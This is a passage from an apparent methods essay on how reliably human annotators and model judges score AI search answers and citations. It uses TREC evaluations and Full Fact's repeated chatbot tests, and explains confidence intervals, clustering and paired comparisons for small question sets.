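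Voorhees measured agreement by dividing the number of documents that both annotators called relevant by the number that at least one called relevant. This overlap was 0.42 between the question writers and one set of annotators, and 0.49 with the other set. These figures are probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that the sample included most of the documents the question writers had called relevant but few of the others, and so missed many disagreements. It estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool.

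Voorhees then checked whether the choice of annotator affected how systems ranked. She had three sets of labels for each of 48 questions, so she picked an annotator at random for each question, scored every system, and repeated the process with different selections. She compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The mean was 0.938, according to NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests*. Two rankings with that tau put about 3% of pairs of systems in opposite orders, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection.

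Rankings can be this stable because a strict annotator lowers every system's score on a question, so their order changes little. Oversights unrelated to the systems also tend to cancel out over many questions.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on 43 short queries with no description of what the searcher wanted. Agreement was worse, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.17 to 0.28 on a four-grade scale. The mean tau was still 0.897, so about 5% of pairs changed order.

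### When the reassurance fails

A system's score can change with the annotator even when the ranking of systems is stable. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, calls the absolute score "not meaningful", partly for this reason. In the TREC 2024 support data, for example, the from-scratch citations score 53% on the human labels and 64% on GPT-4o's, with half credit for partial support, although the two sets of labels rank the runs fairly similarly (tau above 0.79). A claim that half of an answer engine's statements lack support is an absolute score, so Voorhees's result about rankings doesn't show that it is reliable.

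Comparisons between systems with similar scores can also be unreliable. A tau of 0.79 means that about one pair of systems in ten changes order, and those pairs usually have similar scores. Even when tau is high, there can be real doubt about which of the top two systems is better. However, Parry and colleagues found that some pairs, often a ranker built on a large language model and another neural system, frequently changed places despite a large difference in score.

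Rankings also become less trustworthy when developers have used the same labels for years, because systems may learn one annotator's preferences. Parry and colleagues treated their own annotators as search systems and scored them against the original labels. The annotators reached at most about 0.81 out of 1 on a standard ranking measure, and the best systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would match the original annotators better than other people can, which may not help users.

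Annotators' errors that favour certain systems don't cancel out. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations in which annotators who were too strict left rankings stable, but those who were too lenient changed them. It also reports that correcting annotators' errors changed relative scores considerably in a TREC evaluation of legal searches, where people had done much of the searching by hand.

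For AI-generated answers, the equivalent risk is an annotator who prefers a certain style. If that person gives fluent sentences the benefit of the doubt, systems that write fluently will gain on every question, and adding questions won't remove the bias. Voorhees tested relevance labels for documents, not support or completeness labels for answers, so a study of answers should repeat her check on its own labels. This requires at least two annotators per question, so that researchers can rank the systems using different combinations of annotators' labels.

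### What the remedies fix

Training helps most with misunderstandings of the task. In training, annotators label a few examples, compare their choices with the organisers' and ask about the differences. Longer guidelines are less promising. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce errors, and Scholer and colleagues found that annotators were about as inconsistent on long question descriptions as on short ones. For support labels, worked examples on either side of the line between "partial" and "none" would probably help more than a longer definition.

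Training can also lead annotators to agree on judgements that users wouldn't share. If the organisers consider all reasonable inferences acceptable, trained annotators will accept them too, and their high kappa will hide other readers' objections. Qualification tests have the same weakness, because a candidate who disagrees with the organisers on a debatable example fails along with one who didn't read it. Test items should therefore have answers that nobody could seriously dispute.

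Attention checks catch people who stop reading. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) combined them with several other remedies. Trained in-house annotators rated 5,364 AI responses on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness, with three annotators per response. The researchers mixed in deliberately spoiled responses, removed anyone who repeatedly failed to notice them, and had others redo that person's work. A more experienced team also rated 210 responses as a reference, and the annotators' ratings were 91% accurate against it.

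Krippendorff's alpha still averaged only 0.28, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low alpha to lopsided ratings. If so, the 91% is less impressive than it looks. The reference responses were a random sample and would also have been mostly good, so an annotator who rated nearly everything highly could do well on them. The spoiled responses test whether annotators notice obvious faults, but provide little evidence of how well they judge close cases.

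Organisers can check for drift better by showing an annotator the same citation twice, some hours apart, and counting how often the label changes. They can also reduce drift by keeping similar items together. Scholer and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the same TREC questions. When annotators judged documents in order of identification number, 16% of duplicate pairs had conflicting labels. When annotators searched for relevant documents and judged them from ranked lists, which tend to put similar documents close together, only 8% did. The two sets covered different documents, so the order may not explain the whole difference. Grouping also makes it easier for an early mistake to spread to later items.

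Collecting several labels per item reduces the effect of oversights. If three annotators each choose correctly 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain disappears if they all misread the same guideline. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If the three annotators choose "full", "partial" and "none", there is no majority.

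Adjudication, in which another person settles the disputed labels, is cheaper because most items don't need it. Studies can save more by sending the adjudicator only the items that matter most. *Mix and Match* (2018) combines crowd workers with expensive trusted judges, and tests giving the judges either the topics with the most disagreement or the highly ranked documents that most affect the scores.

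An adjudicator who sees only disputes will never find the mistakes that annotators share. In the TREC 2024 re-judging, the fresh annotator gave 18% of the from-scratch disputes a label that neither judge had chosen. An adjudicator limited to the two existing labels would have had to pick one that the fresh annotator thought was wrong. Adjudication may change rankings little. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.956 between rankings from one judge's labels and rankings from adjudicated labels. Adjudication is more valuable when somebody will act on individual labels, for example by removing bad citations.

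Some studies remove annotators who disagree with everyone else. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, had ten annotators rate the relevance and correctness of a chatbot's answers, with two annotators per answer. They excluded anyone whose average Cohen's kappa was below 0.20 and replaced that person's ratings with new ones. A numerical cut-off is better than a decision based on impressions, and researchers should register it before they see the labels so that they can't choose one that gives the result they want.

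The cut-off can still remove the wrong people. The chatbot's answers to suitable questions about COVID-19 averaged 4.71 out of 5 for relevance, and when ratings cluster that close to the top, even careful annotators can have a low kappa. With two annotators per answer, a low kappa doesn't show which of them was at fault. An expert who notices errors that the others miss will look like an outlier. Before excluding anyone, researchers should read a sample of that person's disputed labels. They should also report agreement with and without the excluded annotators.

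Keeping the spread of labels works well for questions that have no single right answer. Parry and colleagues scored each system under many combinations of annotators and looked at how much its score and rank changed. A study of citations could likewise report, for example, that a system's precision is 70% according to the strictest annotator and 82% according to the most lenient. It could also publish all the labels for each answer, so readers can tell a unanimous "full support" from a two-to-one vote.

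But a spread of labels includes mistakes as well as opinions. If one annotator chose "no support" because they overlooked the sentence that gives both ages as 19, that label is a mistake. Researchers could ask annotators to copy out the supporting passage, as Liu and colleagues did, and to give a short reason for each negative label. When two annotators disagree, researchers could then show each of them the other's evidence. Someone who missed a sentence will usually change the label, while someone who read it and still disagrees will keep it, and the study should preserve that disagreement.

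## What a small question set can and cannot show

Having a second or third annotator label every answer takes time that could go to more questions. Most studies have little time to spare, so they usually cut the question set. A recent example is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and manually labelled the repeated answers to 22 of them. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news item on the report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

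The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion
- timeliness, meaning whether the information is current
- consistency over time and across different wordings of a question
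- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". These findings come from 22 questions, and estimating how far they extend to other questions requires some statistics.

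### Why sets are small

Five chatbots answering 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers. If an annotator needed five minutes to score one answer on all five criteria, labelling everything would take about 640 hours. Each extra question would add 350 answers and 29 hours of labelling, plus the time to research a benchmark answer.

Specialist labels cost even more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 labelled contracts that required law students and experienced attorneys and cost an estimated $2 million.

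TREC's organisers had to limit the number of systems they judged as well as the number of questions. In 2024 they received 146 runs that generated answers, but Thakur and colleagues report support labels for only 45 of them.

### The margin around one score

Suppose a chatbot answers 18 of 22 questions correctly, or 82%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is

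p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of questions. Here it gives 66% to 98%. With 21 correct answers, the upper end would be an impossible 104%. With 22, the interval would shrink to a single point at 100%, as if the chatbot could never fail.

The Wilson interval avoids these problems:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a chatbot passes 18 of 22 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from 61% to 93%. It might therefore fail as many as two questions in five or as few as one in fourteen. Even a perfect 22 out of 22 gives an interval from 85% to 100%.

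Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated data, where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came much closer to 95%, so they recommend either.

The better formula doesn't make a small set more informative. For 18 out of 22, both intervals are more than 30 percentage points wide. The Wilson interval is mainly lower, further from 100%.

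### Many labels from few questions

Studies often report thousands of labels, which can hide how few questions they used. Suppose annotators label 30 citations for each of 22 questions, 660 in all, and find that 75% support their statements. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, but it assumes that the labels are independent. Labels for the same question usually aren't. If the web has good pages on a subject, most of the citations will probably be good.

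Statisticians describe this with a within-question correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if labels on the same question are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always identical. With N labels in total and m per question, the number of independent labels that would carry the same information is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 660 labels give as much information as 660 ÷ 6.8, or about 97, independent labels. The margin of error is 8.6 points instead of 3.3. More citations per question would hardly help, because with 22 questions and this correlation the effective number of labels cannot exceed 110.

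The value of 0.2 is only an assumption. At 0.05 the margin would be 5.2 points, and at 0.5 it would be 13. Researchers can estimate the correlation from their own labels, or calculate a clustered standard error, which takes it into account. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the margin is about twice that.)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much clustering can increase the standard error. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one set of results, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the clustered one, which accounts for questions sharing a passage, was 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. When planning an evaluation, the number of sources matters as well as the number of questions (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026).

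Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors can still be too small when there are few clusters. For 22 questions, a common correction widens the margin from 8.6 to about 9.1 points. Underestimates of this general kind seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

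The EBU's study of news assistants had 2,709 responses to only 30 questions, or about 90 per question. The usual formula, which treats responses as independent, would give its headline figure of 45% a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. If responses to the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would be 5.9 points. Some correlation is likely, because error rates differed widely between questions.

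NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims that were circulating in January. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, testers write prompts as three kinds of user, from the curious to the malicious, which would make 30 responses per chatbot. If a chatbot repeated false claims in 9 of the 30, the Wilson interval would run from 17% to 48%, and the real uncertainty would be larger because three prompts about the same claim are not independent tests.

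### Sparse or dense labels

Clustering also helps to explain why TREC judged only the first citation in each sentence, an approach Thakur and colleagues call sparse labelling. The alternative was dense labelling, which would have meant judging several citations per sentence on fewer topics.

The 6,742 labels annotators assigned from scratch come to about 150 per run, or seven for each of 22 topics. If ρ is 0.2, those 150 labels are as informative as about 69 independent ones. If the annotators had judged three citations per sentence instead, 150 labels would have covered only about seven topics and been as informative as about 31 independent ones. Sparse labelling was therefore the better way to estimate how well a run's first citations support its sentences.

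If annotators label only the first citation in each sentence, adding topics won't show whether the other citations are good. A system might put its best source first and fill the rest of the list with poor ones. A study could check for this by labelling every citation in a small random sample of sentences.

One label per question isn't always the best choice either, because each new question takes time to prepare. Survey researchers use a formula for the most efficient number of labels per question:

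m = √((time to prepare a question ÷ time per label) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

If preparing a question takes an hour, a label takes two minutes and ρ is 0.2, the best number of labels per question is about 11. In 60 hours, annotators could then cover 44 questions and produce the equivalent of 161 independent labels. With 30 labels per question, they would cover 30 questions and produce the equivalent of 132 independent labels, and with one label per question, they would cover 58 questions and produce 58 labels.

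### Comparing two systems

Researchers often care more about whether one system beats another than about either system's exact score. A small question set can be more reliable for this comparison than for estimating either score, provided both systems answer the same questions. Hard questions lower both scores, so comparing the systems question by question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty.

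Suppose system A passes 18 of 22 questions and system B passes 12. Only the questions that one system passes and the other fails can show which is better.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 12 | 8 |
| Only A passes | 6 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 0 | 4 |
| Both fail | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the systems are equally good | 3% | 18% |

If the systems were equally good, each question on which they differed would be like a coin toss. Six out of six tosses would rarely land the same way, but a ten-to-four split would be fairly common. Both cases give totals of 18 and 12, so readers can't tell them apart if a study publishes only totals. With fewer than six differing questions, no split can meet the conventional 5% threshold.

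Scores with more than two values, such as the share of supported statements in an answer, carry more information. The next table gives the true difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% threshold. It assumes that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and that the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

| Questions | Same questions, compared one by one | Different questions for each system |
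|---|---|---|
| 22 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 50 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 5 points | 7 points |

Halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many questions. Pairing achieves part of that for free. In this example it halves the variance, the square of the standard error, so 22 shared questions do the work of 44 separate ones. (Miller gives a reduction of only a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

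In the hand-judged table of TREC 2025 results that Upadhyay and colleagues published, Kun-Third scored 0.39 for strict vital recall and LAS-agentic-RAG-agent scored 0.37. That two-point gap is far too small to trust on 22 questions. When a model matched the same nuggets to the answers, the order reversed, with 0.50 for the LAS run and 0.48 for Kun-Third. But 22 questions are plenty to establish the 33-point gap between Kun-Third and the lowest run.

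Testing many differences makes false alarms likely. Five chatbots form ten pairs, so comparing each pair on five criteria takes 50 tests. Even if all the chatbots were equally good, two or three differences could look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a few main comparisons in advance or setting a stricter threshold.

### What repeating a question adds

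A score can be too high or too low because of which questions the researchers chose, which answer the system happened to give, or which annotator judged it. Repeating a question reduces only the effect of chance variation in the system's answers.

*evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. If a chatbot had an 80% chance of answering each of 22 questions correctly, two rounds of the same questions would typically give scores about ten percentage points apart, even though the chatbot had not changed.

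Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ number of questions

K is the number of times the system answers each question. Increasing K reduces only the second term, not the first. In Miller's example, the questions are spread evenly from those the system almost never answers correctly to those it nearly always does. Asking each question twice instead of once then reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. However many times the questions are repeated, the reduction cannot exceed two thirds.

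Under the same assumptions, asking 22 questions 70 times each, which produces 1,540 answers to label, would be as precise as asking 64 different questions once each. A daily test may be even less precise, because answers on consecutive days often come from the same model and similar search results. Full Fact's design would therefore be a very inefficient way to estimate a chatbot's general accuracy.

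But Full Fact also wanted to measure consistency, which one answer can't show. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, a single attempt will usually miss the error, while 70 independent attempts have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. The report's title describes this kind of failure. A user who gets the wrong answer one day can't know that the chatbot would have answered correctly the next.

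Researchers sometimes try to remove the variation by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against it. If a model would get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, lowering the temperature makes it get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its scores on different questions move further apart. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples. Researchers who lower the temperature may also be testing a setting that users never get.

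Neither more questions nor more repetitions will correct an annotator who is too lenient, and the confidence interval takes no account of that bias.

### Which questions the set represents

All the intervals above treat the questions as a random sample from some larger population. Miller calls this larger population a hypothetical, unseen "super-population". For most small question sets, it is hard to say what that population would be.

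Upadhyay and colleagues report that NIST's annotators selected the 22 hand-judged questions at TREC 2025 from a set of 105 "based on their preference", so the 22 were not a random sample. People may prefer questions that they understand or find interesting, and systems may do unusually well or badly on those. The organisers could check for this by comparing automatic scores on the 22 chosen questions with those on the other 83.

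Full Fact's set includes topics on which rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Including them is a sensible way to find errors that could affect someone's rights, but it also means the share of wrong answers could be much higher than in everyday use, where people ask for recipes and football scores. An interval of 61% to 93% would not account for this difference, because it covers only random variation in which questions were selected.

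The 22 questions may matter in their own right, and the report can legitimately be read as covering only how chatbots answered them in these ten weeks. On that reading, the choice of questions causes no sampling error, and the repeated answers make the results quite precise. But that reading doesn't support a headline that chatbots are wrong about civic questions in general some percentage of the time.

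To support the broader claim, researchers could draw questions at random from a log of real searches. They could also divide the log into types, draw some questions from each, and weight the results by how often people ask each type. With 22 questions, though, each type would contain only a few. If a chatbot passed all five health questions, the interval for its pass rate on health questions would run from 57% to 100%.

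A chosen set of questions can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy better than a random set of the same size. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 100 selected questions with an average error of under 2 points. With 100 random questions, the average error would be about 3.5 points for a model that gets 75% right. One of the paper's methods selects questions whose results predict those on many others, but it can fail for a model with unusual strengths, such as one specialised in a single field. It also needs earlier models' results on the full test, which rarely exist when people have to judge every answer.

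### When the product changes

Live chatbots can change during a study. Full Fact encountered this problem in a trial earlier in 2026, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The charity sampled three versions of Gemini through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. Full Fact acknowledges it can't tell which version people are using in apps or online. When Google tried the claims on the Gemini website after hearing from the charity, "they were consistently debunked".

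Both results could be accurate. The website may have used a different model, searched the web differently, or changed in the meantime. Researchers would have to send the same questions to the app and the API on the same day, and save the answers, to tell these explanations apart.

Asking the same questions every day makes changes easier to see. If a chatbot gives one answer for five weeks and another for the next five, an update is a more likely explanation than chance. The ten-week average would then describe neither version, so a study should also show results by date. Researchers can compare the two periods question by question, as they would two systems, but in either case a difference of a few points on 22 questions could easily be luck.

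Publishing the questions also makes later scores harder to interpret. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises a public, auditable benchmark with full results, and the October report's appendix includes the questions and benchmark answers. Outsiders can therefore challenge the labels, which is valuable with so few questions, but companies can also correct those 22 answers without improving anything else. Full Fact plans more assessments over the next year, and higher scores on the published questions would be weak evidence of general progress.

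New questions each time would prevent this, but then a higher score might only mean that the new questions were easier. Full Fact could keep some published questions for comparison over time and add new ones whose answers companies had not seen. If scores rose only on the published questions, that would suggest companies had made fixes aimed at those questions.

### What small sets do well

Some judgements take more time per answer than is practical in a large study. For example, an annotator must know both the English and Scottish rules to notice that an answer gives the English one to someone in Scotland. With 22 questions, fact checkers can research each one properly, write a benchmark answer and discuss the difficult cases. A larger set with careless labels would narrow the interval around the estimate, but the estimate itself would be wrong.

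Large studies have this problem whenever people could reasonably dispute the labels. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections will be materially flawed. Experts judged four chatbots' 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error for one chatbot's overall score would be less than two percentage points. But the definition of a flaw includes "a clear partisan lean" alongside factual errors and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. Someone who disagreed with the experts about what counts as partisan could arrive at a very different figure, however large the sample.

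A small set can also prove that a failure happens. One saved answer that gives an outdated benefit rule shows, without a confidence interval, that the chatbot can make this mistake, and the company can start looking for the cause. If the same failure appears on several unrelated questions, it probably isn't specific to one topic.

Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. Full Fact found no chatbot repeating the core misinformation behind its sensitive questions, which is reassuring about those questions. But if a chatbot repeated misinformation on 2% of such questions, a random set of 22 would miss the problem 64% of the time. A set of 200 would miss it only 2% of the time. Rare failures are a concern for public information. The Open Data Institute, which tested models on questions about British public services, found "extremely high variance" and a "long tail" in the quality of their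 answers. A small question set may miss that tail, and a good average can hide it.

### Which claims each size supports

The table assumes that researchers draw the questions at random, label each answer once and find that 80% pass (82% for the set of 22). The claims about gaps use the same assumptions as the earlier table on comparing systems.

| Questions | 95% Wilson interval | What the set can support |
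|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | A particular failure happens. One system is drastically worse than another. |
| 22 | 61% to 93% | A failure recurs across topics. Two systems differ by about 15 points or more. |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | Most answers pass. Two systems differ by about 10 points or more. |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | The pass rate is known to within about 6 points. Two systems differ by about 5 points or more. |
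| 3,000 | 79% to 81% | The pass rate is known to within 1 or 2 points. Broad topics can have separate scores, and rare failures are likely to appear. |

If the questions were hand-picked, the intervals don't apply to ordinary use, however many questions there are. The first column counts questions, not labels, so a study that labels 3,000 citations from 22 answers still belongs in the second row.

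Full Fact's main findings mostly fit that row. Its report can support the claims that leading chatbots sometimes present old rules as current and that some answer the same question differently on different days. It could also show that one chatbot did far worse than the rest on these 22 questions. Ranking five chatbots a few points apart would need hundreds of questions, and estimating an error rate for British users would need a sample of the questions they ask.

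## Extending human labels with model judges

People can rarely label answers to hundreds of questions by hand, so most large studies use model judges. Usually people label a sample, the model labels everything, and researchers use the sample to measure how well the two agree. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, is typical. GPT-4o mini assigned all the labels, and three annotators checked 200 samples for each of five kinds of label. Cohen's kappa between the model and the annotators' majority label ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

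How much agreement is enough depends on whether researchers want to rank systems, score one system or label individual citations. Suppose a model judge passes 80% of an answer engine's 5,000 citations. People also judge 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes** | 134 | 30 |
| **Model fails** | 6 | 30 |

This model is unreliable for judging individual citations because it passes half of the 60 that people rejected. It also overstates the system's score, passing 82% of the sample when people pass 70%. But if it overstates every system's score by about 12 points, it will still rank the systems correctly.

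Model judges can also be too strict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a model judge and a human team agreed on how to rank the models, but the judge rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team rated 41.8% useful.

### Checking the judge

A model judge's measured agreement with humans depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did. Studies should therefore say who their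 annotators were.

How often model judges agree with humans can also depend on the individual annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators each checked about 100 claims that three model judges had also labelled. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. The second annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, most of which the researchers considered borderline overstatements. The annotators labelled different claims, so the gap in agreement may simply mean that one set was harder.

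Both sets contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, as labeled by Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges. Balancing a sample gives annotators more claims with the rarer label to check. But researchers then have to reweight the results to estimate agreement on ordinary answers, where most claims may be supported.

Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and the human annotators all ranked three ways of setting up a legal task in the same order. But the highest correlation between any judge and the human rankings was only 0.33. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that judges tend to disagree with people on the same items, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

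The choice of judge can matter even within one company's models. Zendel and colleagues compared their system with a baseline on 20 questions before submitting it to TREC 2026. The system won 17.5% of comparisons when GPT-5.6-Sol judged, 25.0% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 45.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Sol's result alone suggests the system is clearly worse than the baseline, while Luna's suggests the two are close.

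*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well as overall agreement. If a "positive" is a citation that people pass, the judge in the example above has a sensitivity of 96% (134 of 140) and a specificity of 50% (30 of 60). The low specificity matters most to anyone looking for bad citations, because the judge passes half of the citations that people fail.

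### People and models at TREC 2025

Upadhyay and colleagues scored runs from the TREC 2025 search task twice, first with human relevance labels and then with labels from a group of language models. The two rankings were close when the organisers averaged each run's scores over all 22 questions, but scores on single questions varied much more. The best run scored 0.69 with human labels and 0.68 with model labels on a measure of its first 30 results.

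The individual labels agreed much less. In a separate task, teams submitted their own relevance labels for comparison with NIST's. The best submissions matched the human labels on only 30% to 34% of passages. Exact agreement is a demanding test, because the scale has five levels and a 3 counts as wrong if the annotator chose 4. But the highest kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also low at 0.21. One submission with 32% agreement had a kappa of 0.01, so it did about as well as chance.

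The organisers' own submission, "ensemble_umbrela1", was apparently the same kind of model group that they used to score the search runs. It matched 27% of the human labels. A judge can therefore fail to match most human labels exactly and still rank runs well, much as people can disagree on labels without changing the ranking.

The completeness scores were less close. People and GPT-4.1 matched the same edited nuggets to 20 runs, and all 20 scored higher when the model did the matching. Average strict vital recall was 0.34 with the model and 0.25 with people. Even so, only 14 of the 190 pairs of runs changed order.

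The model inflated some runs' scores more than others, so subtracting nine points from every automatic score wouldn't fix the problem. It added 3 points to genSubQ_merge and 16 to LAS-agentic-RAG-selector, which moved up from sixth place to third.

Agreement on vital nuggets also fell as models did more of the work. It was highest when a model only matched nuggets that people had edited, lower when models also wrote the nuggets, and lowest when they judged relevance as well. *DoGMaTiQ* found a similar pattern for written reports. Rankings based on its automatic nuggets had a Kendall's tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human nuggets, but 0.505 with rankings from fully manual judgements.

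Models were more lenient about support as well. The table gives examples from both TREC evaluations.

| Measure | Run | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vital recall, RAG 2025 | LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Weighted precision, RAG 2025 | hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Weighted precision, RAG 2025 | no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Nugget coverage, RAGTIME 2025 | extractive_rag | 0.227* | 0.498 |
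| Sentence support, RAGTIME 2025 | cru-ablR-PlaidX | 0.643* | 0.934 |

*Mostly human: a model supplied some of the support labels.

### RAGTIME's missing labels

People made 17,071 of the 25,032 support labels for RAGTIME's short reports, and GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961. Unjudged citations were 32% of the total, although the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* at one point calls them "rare".

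A weak model judge has little effect on scores when it supplies few labels. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used text-matching software to label 94.1% of reference details and a model to judge the rest. The model agreed with a person on 80.4% of the details in a sample, but even if all its judgments had been wrong, the overall score would have changed by at most 5.9 points. RAGTIME's model could have changed scores much more.

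The organisers tested GPT-5 Mini on 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, half of them supported. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. These are almost equal, so the model must have labelled about as many pairs as supported as people had. On the missing pairs, however, it seems to have labelled nearly everything as unsupported, since counting them all that way barely changes the scores. Either the missing pairs were unusually bad or the model was stricter on them than in the test.

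This affects how to read the largest gap in the table, where an automatic system running on a Llama 3 model gave cru-ablR-PlaidX 0.934 for support and the mostly human evaluation gave it 0.643. That team's short reports had about one citation per sentence. If 32% of the run's labels were missing and GPT-5 Mini rejected them all, people must have accepted about 94% of the sentences they judged (0.643 ÷ 0.682). The missing labels might therefore account for most of the gap. Publishing each run's support score from the human labels alone would help settle this.

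The two evaluations also ranked the runs differently. Kendall's tau was 0.663 for support, 0.549 for nugget coverage and 0.622 for F1, which means about one pair of runs in five changed order on F1. A version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores was even lower, at 0.496, so the disagreements weren't mainly about near-ties.

### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

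RAGTIME's organisers conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem, as long as systems include reasonable checks. The automatic scores support this conclusion, with several runs above 0.9, but no run scores above 0.643 in the mostly human evaluation. The missing labels may have made those lower scores too low, and RAGTIME's strict support rule also reduces them.

The other TREC 2025 evaluation is a useful comparison because people supplied the support labels and partial support earned half credit. The run cru-ablR, from the same team as cru-ablR-PlaidX, scored 0.81 for weighted precision with the human labels and 0.90 with a model's. Only seven of more than 50 runs scored above 0.70, and the run with the best citations, no-llm-refined, covered just 6% of the vital nuggets.

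The organisers' claim may therefore be close to true for systems that check their citations carefully, but it doesn't describe most systems at TREC. The automatic scores can't establish the claim, because models accepted many citations that people rejected, even where the human labels were complete.

### Correcting a score with human labels

A study can use a biased judge to score a system if it measures the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice that researchers would otherwise face. A small set of human labels gives an imprecise score, and a large set of model labels gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, combines them:

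corrected score = model's score on everything + (people's score on the sample − model's score on the sample)

In the example at the start of this section, that is 80% + (70% − 82%) = 68%. The model passed 82% of the sample but only 80% of the full set, so the sample was probably a little easier, which is why the result is lower than the people's 70%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ 200 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 5,000)

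The difference for each citation is the human label minus the model's, where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. It is −1 for the 30 citations that only the model passed, +1 for the 6 that only people passed, and 0 for the rest. The variance is 0.166 for these differences and 0.16 for the model's labels. If the labels are independent, the margin of error is about 5.7 points.

The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, so the gain is small. Without the model, people would need to label about 245 citations to reach 5.7 points, so the 5,000 model labels saved about 45 human labels.

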